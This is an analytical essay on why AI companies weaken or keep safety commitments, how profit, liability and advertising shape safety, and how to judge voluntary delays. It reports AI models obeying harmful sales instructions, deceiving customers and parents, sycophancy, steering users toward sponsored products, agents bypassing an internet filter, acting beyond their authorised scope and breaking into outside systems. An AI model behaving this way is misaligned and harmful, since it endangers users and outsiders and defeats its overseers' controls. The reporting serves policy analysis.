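Williams and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, found that at least six companies compare their models' risks with those of competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, added a clause in April 2025 that lets it reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

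Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but can still apply weaker security to a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. Meta counts a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe couldn't happen without it, so Meta's model might not count if a rival's is equally dangerous. Microsoft and Amazon measure how much a model adds to the tools people already have.

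These clauses make some sense, because a terrorist who can already use one company's unguarded model may gain little from a second one. But as Williams and colleagues point out, this assumes that he knows about the first model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from combining the two. The argument also fails for accidents. If one in a million users of an unguarded model were seriously harmed, a company with 100 million users would add 100 victims, whatever its rivals did.

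The company also has to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, and it saves money if it decides they are weak. OpenAI's condition about staying more protective helps somewhat, because two companies that both kept to it couldn't keep undercutting each other. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful firm in the industry. Anthropic's clause in version 2.2 had no such lower limit.

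People outside the companies also suggested these clauses. In September 2024 Karnofsky recommended that early promises include "escape clauses" for cases where a less careful company was close to overtaking the one that made the promise, and METR had drafted sample wording. METR doesn't sell AI models, so its support suggests there were reasons for such clauses other than profit.

### Google's weapons pledge

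Google's pledge on weapons was much simpler than a safety framework. In 2018, Google published AI principles after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on goals that included national security.

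Commercial motives may also have played a part, since the old list ruled out some defence contracts. But the stated reason is rivalry between countries, which would exist even if Google earned nothing from defence work. A flaw in the rule's wording is a less plausible explanation, because the pledge needed no tests or thresholds and the company could have clarified an ambiguous term without deleting the whole list.

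### How well companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) graded sixteen companies on an earlier set of eight commitments, made in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. They used a detailed scoring guide and based the grades on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

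A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The study therefore can't show how many companies broke their promises, but it does show that outsiders often can't check.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French nonprofit SaferAI, grades the twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and assign responsibility for risks. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent, so every company could have scored much higher by adopting practices its competitors already use. The grades are for written policies, and a company with a poor document could still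 behave carefully.

A company can also weaken a promise by how it interprets the text. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several disputes recorded by the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In one of them, xAI's framework barred it from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on one test. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

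OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher read OpenAI's safety promises as requiring safeguards at that rating against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz thought the text was clear. Google released a much improved version of its Deep Think system and at first relied on tests of an older model. It later said it had run additional safety evaluations.

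The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases don't show how often companies follow their rules. But in each case, the company selling the model settled the disagreement about the rules itself before the release.

### A prediction from 2024

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted much of this in July 2024. They wrote, in a line Gallagher quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't pay for expensive training runs if safety promises might stop a company from selling the resulting model. They also argued that even founders who cared about safety would have to act like profit-maximisers to stay at the frontier.

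They also doubted that public pressure could enforce the promises, since Meta had published no such policy at the time and had suffered little for it. They feared that lawmakers who started from these documents would inherit the companies' preferences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that California, New York and the European Union have since built on the documents.

Anthropic dropped the central promise of its framework nineteen months after Hermle and Leicht's prediction. They were right that the promise would be easy to remove, but why Anthropic removed it is less certain, because no public evidence shows that an investor or supplier asked for the change. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and added new reporting duties.

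### The case for version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later joined Anthropic, has defended the change at length. He has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife's equity. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that he had hoped voluntary policies would become a minimum standard for regulation if politicians wanted to act. If they didn't, the policies might be the best protection available, but one company acting alone would never be enough.

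Political support has been weaker than he hoped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. This is the top-right case in the payoff table, where A pauses and B continues.

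Karnofsky also says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could force Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments as a result. But if a bad test result no longer stops the company automatically, its researchers have less reason to play the result down.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model poses a significant danger even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements.

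Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers can criticise a decision but can't stop it. In the payoff example, an inspector helps because A changes its behaviour after learning that B has cheated. A risk report will have a similar effect only if regulators, customers or employees act on it.

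Critics mainly object that Anthropic let people believe it had promised more than it had. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this. One commenter under his post says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Another says people made career decisions because of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust for similar reasons. Changing a promise affects employees who joined because of it, even if the new policy is better.

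### Commerce, rivalry or a badly drawn rule

A company can weaken its safety framework because of commercial pressure, because of competition that would exist even without profit, or because a rule was badly written. These causes overlap, since a company that falls behind loses both money and influence.

Companies seem to make some revisions mostly because they have learned that a rule works badly. In 2024 Anthropic extended the time allowed between full sets of tests from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. The change saved effort, but it could also lead to better tests. A company that is only fixing flawed rules should replace them with ones that protect people about as well, and should sometimes make its rules stricter. Anthropic did the latter when it gave the trust more power over outside reviews.

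The pause promise is harder to explain this way. If the main problem was that Anthropic had a reason to underrate its own models, it could have kept the promise and reduced the bias by asking an outside body to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic would still have lost just as much by pausing alone, so concern about that loss probably explains why it removed the promise instead of giving someone else the decision.

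Companies may weaken their promises to avoid losing revenue or to avoid losing influence. Google DeepMind helps to separate these motives, because Alphabet can fund it without new investors. It adopted language about competitors within a few months of Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that a company doesn't have to depend on outside investors to make this change. But the timing is weak evidence that competition caused it. Sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, which explains why so many appeared in February 2025. Alphabet also wants to make money from AI, so fear of losing revenue could still be a motive.

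Competition didn't push every company in the same direction. Google removed its broadest sentence about competitors five months before Anthropic made most of its pause promise depend on them. Anthropic changed its policy because it expected competitive pressure, and wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one company paused while others raced ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen".

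Anthropic's explanation could be tested by whether it keeps one of its remaining promises, which is to delay a highly capable model if every relevant competitor has stronger protections. If independent inspectors confirmed that they all did, and Anthropic released its model anyway, it could no longer blame its rivals, and commercial pressure would be the more likely explanation. If it instead delayed the model until its own protections caught up, that would support Gallagher's view that the old promise failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

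## When profit pays for safety and when it does not

Competition gave Anthropic a reason to drop its promise to pause, but it can also push AI companies to make their products safer. A business that puts a chatbot on its website loses customers if the chatbot insults them or gives them bad advice, so it will pay more for a model that does neither. If enough businesses do this, wanting to make money can make an AI company more careful.

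### The case for profit

A company that sells successful models can give its safety researchers the newest models and a lot of computing power. Anthropic devoted only about 6 percent of its research computing to safety in one week of July 2026, but that is probably far more than a university could afford.

Poor companies may also be more careless. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies in which firms with thin profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund his research.

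Customers can reward safety, and rivals may then copy whatever won those customers, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Selling a model widely exposes faults that a small group of testers would miss. It also lets more people benefit from a safe model, which was Lambert's point about the perfectly safe system that nobody uses. If a product causes harm, courts can make the company pay, and insurers can charge careless companies more.

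These are good arguments as long as an unsafe model costs its maker money. That depends on who gets hurt, whether they notice and whether they can do anything about it.

### Two firms that compete on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes what happens when unsafe models do cost money. In its theoretical model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

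The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, the firms decide whether to add training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost of producing one unit is

c = a + b/n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and n is the effective amount of safety training data. The second term is the extra cost of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation. It equals b when n is 1, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it.

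Suppose two firms have a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and β = 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. When n is 1, each unit costs 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Raising n to 4 halves the accident cost, because the square root of 4 is 2, so the unit cost falls to 0.4. Halving the accident cost again would take 16 units of data, so each improvement takes more data than the last.

A firm's sales depend on its own cost, its rival's cost, and how similar their products are, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the similarity is 0.5, each firm sells (1.5 − 2 × its own cost + 0.5 × its rival's cost) ÷ 3.75 per unit of market size. Its profit, before fees and the cost of training, is the square of that number.

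| Who raises n from 1 to 4 | Firm A's unit cost | Firm B's unit cost | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Only A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.035 |

If only A trains its model further, A gains 0.024 and B loses 0.005. Part of A's gain therefore comes from customers it takes from B, and the industry gains only 0.019.

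Now suppose the extra training costs each firm 0.020 (an invented figure). If B does no extra training, A can raise its profit from 0.040 to 0.044 by doing it. If B does the extra training, A can raise its profit from 0.035 to 0.038 by doing it too. A is better off with the extra training in both cases, and so is B. Both firms therefore end up with 0.038, although each would have made 0.040 if neither had done it. This is why Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than is best for industry profit.

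Customers are better off, since the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64 and they suffer fewer accidents. By Tsoy's formula, with a similarity of 0.5, at least eight firms must compete for their investment to exceed the level that would be best for customers and companies together.

Rivalry made both companies less careful in the earlier example about whether to pause, but it makes Tsoy's firms more careful because safety training lowers the cost of what they sell. Adding more rivals doesn't always make them more careful still, since each firm then sells less and gains less from making every sale a little safer.

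### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider is in a weaker position than the firms because it has already paid for its safety training when it negotiates fees, and each firm will try to keep as much of the benefit as it can. Suppose training costs the provider 8 and saves two firms 6 each. The industry would gain 4, but if the provider recovers only half of those savings through higher fees, it gets 6 back and loses 2, so it won't do the training. The firms could together afford to pay for it, but nobody arranges the payment because each firm bargains separately.

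With four firms, the same training would save 24, and the provider would get 12 back. A provider with many customers may therefore invest a lot, sometimes so much that the firms add nothing themselves. Tsoy also finds that a provider invests more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges per use.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are providers when they sell other businesses access to their models. The more encouraging half of Tsoy's result is about those businesses. It may also apply to the three companies when they sell a chatbot directly to the public, since they then bear more of any damage to their reputation.

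Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk and considers smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. A travel agency can count complaints about bad advice and work out what they cost, but no company can learn in the same way how often its model will help someone start an epidemic, and most of the harm would fall on others.

### Eight models with orders to sell

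The firms Tsoy describes want safer models because they pay for accidents. But a shop that sells useless supplements might prefer a chatbot that doesn't mention the side effects if its customers, rather than the shop, bear the harm.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested how models behave for a business like this. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each one, the model worked as a sales assistant and could see profit margins, and the products with the highest margins were also the most likely to harm the buyer. They ran every scenario with five sets of instructions, from a neutral request to help customers to an order to treat revenue as all that mattered and leave out warnings that might put buyers off.

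Another AI model played the customer, and a third scored each conversation from 1 (the assistant protected the customer) to 10 (it fully obeyed harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden call a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure, although most of these cases involve harm to one customer. The table shows the share of conversations that scored 7 or more under the strongest instructions.

| Model | Company | All scenarios | Healthcare |
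|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Alibaba | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 41% | 54% |

When a customer on blood thinners asked whether a supplement was safe, Grok 4.1 said there were no known interactions and discouraged the customer from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro recommended a cleaning product after noting in its reasoning that the ingredients would produce toxic gas.

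The models did not become more careful when the possible harm was greater. Five of the eight did somewhat worse in the more dangerous scenarios, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.48. The other three, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, showed no clear relationship.

Claude Opus 4.5 got the best result and was also the judge, so its scoring could have been biased. To check this, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related scenarios, and both favoured Claude models by about as much as Claude did. Human scores on 100 conversations also agreed closely with Claude's. This makes a biased judge unlikely. But the simulated customer was also a Claude model, and the checks on the judge can't show whether that affected the results.

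Some failures had little to do with commercial pressure. Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a secret trip to Syria and offered to invent an exchange programme to deceive the parents, even under neutral instructions to put safety first. The levels of pressure also overlap, since one example labelled moderate gave the model the sole aim of maximising revenue. All the customers were simulated, so the percentages don't show how often real shoppers get dangerous advice.

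The test still shows that a company can sell its models to businesses and train them to resist harmful sales instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on product revenue, and their models did best. Google needs outside investors less, yet its model had the second-worst result. Dependence on revenue therefore doesn't explain the ranking. How each company trains its models seems more important, although the study didn't examine this.

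### An update that users liked

Users can also reward a model for behaviour that harms them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

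OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

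OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the new version. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

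By Sunday 27 April, two days after finishing the release, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. This supports the argument that wide use reveals faults, and OpenAI makes a similar point about problems too subtle for its tests to catch. But users found this fault, and some of them were relying on ChatGPT for very personal advice.

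It is less clear that the search for profit caused the problem. OpenAI treated users' approval as a measure of what was good for them, and a charity that trained its chatbot on users' ratings could have made the same mistake. But a company that depends on sales has a strong reason to make it, since people who enjoy a product are likely to keep using it.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company then said that it would stop a launch over problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even when user trials looked good. OpenAI adopted this safety-motivated rule when it was already a large consumer business. However, the company decides for itself whether a model's behaviour is bad enough to stop a launch.

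### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026. Before that, it earned no more from subscribers who spent more time in ChatGPT, and long conversations raised its computing costs. It still wanted people to enjoy the product enough to renew. Advertising gives it another reason to keep people talking, because a longer conversation has room for more advertisements.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) tries to deal with this in advance. It promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and will always be separate and labelled, and that advertisers will not see conversations. It also says "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and ranks users' trust above revenue. During the test, OpenAI would not show ads near topics such as health or politics, or to anyone it believed to be under 18.

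OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it lets more people use AI. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisements help pay for free access to a product with more than a billion weekly users, and were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. That is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, compared with $96 a year for ChatGPT Go, the cheapest US subscription. This contribution was small but growing quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI was on track for $2.5 billion of bookings for the year.

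By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT's ad service, which OpenAI said was available in 89 countries. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or aim for a result such as a purchase, so OpenAI has a financial interest in whether people act on the ads they see. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that in September the company also began testing agents sponsored by businesses. OpenAI says it is exploring "more native" ways for businesses to deal with users, which could make it harder to tell an answer from an advertisement.

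Research on sponsored recommendations suggests that this line is worth defending. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored products than for others, a difference of 96 percentage points. They also attached more warnings to the alternatives. Models that had sponsored products among the options but no instruction to promote them described all the products in much the same way. In the same study, persuasion by a chatbot nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites this result as evidence that such advertising can exploit people's trust.

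Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short addition to the user's request stopped all twelve tested models from favouring sponsored products. Harmful sponsored products were an exception, which the paper treats as a matter for policy. Few people are likely to know this trick, and someone who trusts an assistant has no reason to look for it.

OpenAI's rule about answers also leaves a gap, because an assistant can steer customers through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about the feature on which a sponsored product is strongest. Suppose a sponsor's laptop has the best screen but a poor battery. If the assistant asks how much the screen matters and never mentions the battery, it can rank the laptops honestly on the customer's answers and still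 recommend the wrong one. The study shows this only with simulated shoppers, and there is no public evidence that ChatGPT does it.

OpenAI reported in March, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, that its measures of consumer trust had not changed. This is mildly reassuring, but its measures of what users liked had also looked good before the GPT-4o update. Independent researchers could test the promise better by asking ChatGPT the same questions with and without ads, then comparing its answers and the questions it asks in return.

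The promises have a commercial purpose too. People would stop asking ChatGPT for advice if they thought advertisers had bought the answers, and advertisers would then lose interest. In October, OpenAI described controls to keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations and away from emotionally vulnerable users, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. It presented them as protection for brands. In this case the advertisers, who are the paying customers, want much the same rule as someone who cares about users. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned over the advertisements, feared that OpenAI would give up its rules once the money became important. OpenAI has run advertisements for less than a year, which is too short a time to tell whether she was right.

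### What liability and insurance can add

Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers who know that a product is dangerous can refuse to buy it or pay less for it, which gives the company some financial reason to make it safer even without lawsuits. That incentive is weaker when customers can't judge the danger, as with a chatbot that flatters them. Someone who lives downstream from a factory can't protect themselves by refusing to buy its products, so they must rely on the law.

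The law can make a company pay only what it has. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident with $3 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $30 billion a year. A start-up worth $10 billion would lose everything in the accident, but its expected loss is only $100 million a year. A company worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of $10 billion a year, so it has a hundred times as much financial reason to prevent the accident.

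Commercial success therefore makes liability work better. But even the larger company would lose money on a precaution that cost $20 billion a year and removed a $30 billion risk. The example also holds only if the victims could prove in court that the company was responsible, which might be hard if a criminal had misused the model.

A company's finances also affect how careful it is. Trout describes a theoretical study by Evans and Gilpatric in which firms take more care when accidents are the main threat to their survival, and less when their main worry is low profit. Anthropic has a lot of cash but also owes suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming years. A bad year for sales could shift its main worry from accidents towards low profit.

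Insurance could help when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. If the law required the start-up to insure against the full $3 trillion, an insurer would have to charge about $30 billion a year. The start-up couldn't pay that and would have to make its model safer or stop selling it. The larger company would save money by taking the $20 billion precaution if its insurer lowered the premium enough in return. Insurers can also do safety work that competing companies neglect. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

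But no ordinary insurer could pay out $3 trillion. Trout proposes a law that would lead the main AI developers to form a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, preferably owned jointly by them. He notes that the US government already backs insurance against nuclear accidents and terrorism. Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes, and insurers sometimes charge too little to win business. Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to develop without a mandate.

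Moving existing liability from one company to another may do very little for safety. In Tsoy's model, when part of the cost of accidents shifts from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and everyone invests as much in safety as before. Making companies liable for harm that nobody had been paying for does increase investment in safety if training can prevent most of that harm. Otherwise, it mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment in safety may fall.

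### Which harms customers will pay to avoid

Customers will pay to avoid harm that they suffer themselves and can recognise. A business notices when a model invents facts, leaks the business's data or insults its clients, and can switch to another provider. Frontier AI companies would therefore probably work on these faults even if nobody there cared about safety. Flattery and hidden persuasion are harder to notice, so customers may reward them by mistake. When a business uses a model to sell something harmful, the business, which is the paying customer, gains while the user suffers.

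Outsiders have the least protection. In 2025 Trout gave the example of a model that escapes to other servers while its developer is still testing it and commits major cybercrimes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, though the results were much less serious. OpenAI's customers had not bought those agents and could not have asked for a safer version. OpenAI then added costly monitoring and said it would not bill customers for it, so a company will sometimes pay to protect outsiders. But it did so after an embarrassing incident, and if the first incident is a catastrophe, adding protection afterwards might be too late.

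Some precautions protect both the company and the public. A company that guards its model weights keeps competitors from copying a valuable product and criminals from using it to do harm. Other precautions make the product worse for honest customers. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens protects the public, but it will also block some questions from vaccine researchers, who may then switch to a competitor with a weaker filter.

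## When companies delay or withhold models at a cost

Anthropic already runs a strict filter of this kind. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that biologists joke about how much the filter blocks and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. If he is right, Anthropic keeps losing business to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people. Several companies also held back models or paused training in 2026, usually after something went wrong.

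### Why a delay is better evidence than a statement

A company that only wants to look careful can publish the same statement as one that cares about safety, since the statement costs almost nothing to write. But it has much less reason than the company that cares about safety to accept a delay that loses money.

An expensive delay can be much stronger evidence of caution than a safety statement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all AI companies have a real norm of caution, and that nine in ten of those publish a statement about safety, as do eight in ten of the others. Seeing a statement would then raise the probability that a company has the norm from 50 percent to only 53 percent. Suppose also that 40 percent of the companies with the norm accept an expensive delay in a given year, compared with 5 percent of the others. Seeing such a delay would raise the probability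 from 50 percent to 89 percent. A year without one would lower it only to 39 percent, because a careful company may have had nothing it needed to delay.

These results depend on how often companies without the norm delay models for other reasons. Four questions help to judge that in a real case.

- Was it costly? A company that loses nothing may just want good publicity.
- Was it voluntary? A government may have ordered the delay, or the model may not have been ready.
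- Did it come before an incident or public pressure? Afterwards, even a careless company has to repair the damage.
- Did anyone outside check it? Otherwise the company may have delayed less than it claims.

A case that fails one of these tests can still be evidence of a norm, but it leaves another explanation open.

### Mythos, February to June 2026

According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June. Until then it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The model was good at exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had similar tools. Amodei says that releasing the model to everyone would have made more economic sense, and that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month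 lead.

The cost of withholding Mythos is hard to confirm. Anthropic's valuation rose from the $380 billion given in Dubach's *Two Anthropics* to $965 billion in May, when most customers still couldn't buy the model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that business customers kept paying premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. Anthropic might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. A shortage of computing power may also explain why Anthropic withheld the model. The company ran short later in the year, and if it was already short in the spring, it could not have served every customer anyway.

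The timing is better evidence, because Anthropic restricted Mythos about five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and so was not reacting to that attack. No government order is known to have required the restriction, although Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic into several of the decisions Amodei is proud of. He doesn't say which. Outsiders could check at least the model's abilities, since the partners used it and METR added an early version to its public chart in May.

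thezvi's *AI #165* notes that members of an online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April, despite the restriction. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Defenders therefore had a head start of months. Amodei says many companies used it to secure their systems, but he gives no figures.

### Pauses after something had gone wrong

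OpenAI paused more of its work than any other company in 2026, but each pause followed an incident. On 18 August, about a month after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

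On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

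Giving up a planned launch is expensive, especially for a company preparing to sell shares while its main rival is about to do the same. But a company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might also have shelved this model, because customers who ask an agent to correct one database don't want it to change another and would soon have complained.

The September pause is somewhat better evidence of caution, because OpenAI could have repaired the filter and stopped only the affected run. It is less clear how much work stopped. METR investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, but the public account of the pauses comes mainly from OpenAI, and the company may have used the idle computing power for other work. Any later pause would be harder to call voluntary. By October, eight states suing OpenAI were asking a court to bar it from further testing of advanced models until it had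 adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Anthropic's summer pause has the same weakness. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

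### Google's limited release and Meta's delay

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Companies often start with a few users to find faults or because they lack computing power, so a limited launch alone is weak evidence that a company is holding a model back for safety. The evidence would be stronger if Google named the danger that worried it and the safeguard that would allow wider access. The announcement also came after a summer of hacking incidents and one day after Google signed a White House accord on safety controls. Alphabet's other income makes waiting easier for Google than for a company that depends on selling its models.

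Mark Zuckerberg disclosed in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Someone can consistently hold back a faulty model and think each company should decide for itself. But the delay was a useful example for someone arguing against a joint slowdown, and Zuckerberg mentioned it three days after Amodei had called for one. Outsiders don't know the original launch date, so they can't work out how long Meta waited or what it lost. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model does not threaten its main business.

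### Anthropic's delay after its listing

Amodei promised in a message on 19 November, the day of the listing, to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted by Hindustan Times. Taken alone, this is the sort of statement that moved the odds from 50 to 53 percent.

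Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a more expensive step by delaying pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining was moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable.

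No written promise appears to have forced Anthropic to delay in November, since it had weakened its pause promise in February. In October, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would host outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. The November delay went further than he had expected.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay would halve its lead. The lost revenue is probably less significant, because Anthropic can still sell its current models. METR had also found three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases those on schedule, customers may not notice the delay until well into 2027.

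Training runs also start late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and November was almost over when Amodei made his announcement. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could check whether the run had been ready to start.

| Case in 2026 | Costly? | Voluntary? | Before an incident or pressure? | Checked from outside? |
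|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, February to June | Probably | Apparently | Yes, before the July attack | Partly, since partners and METR used the model |
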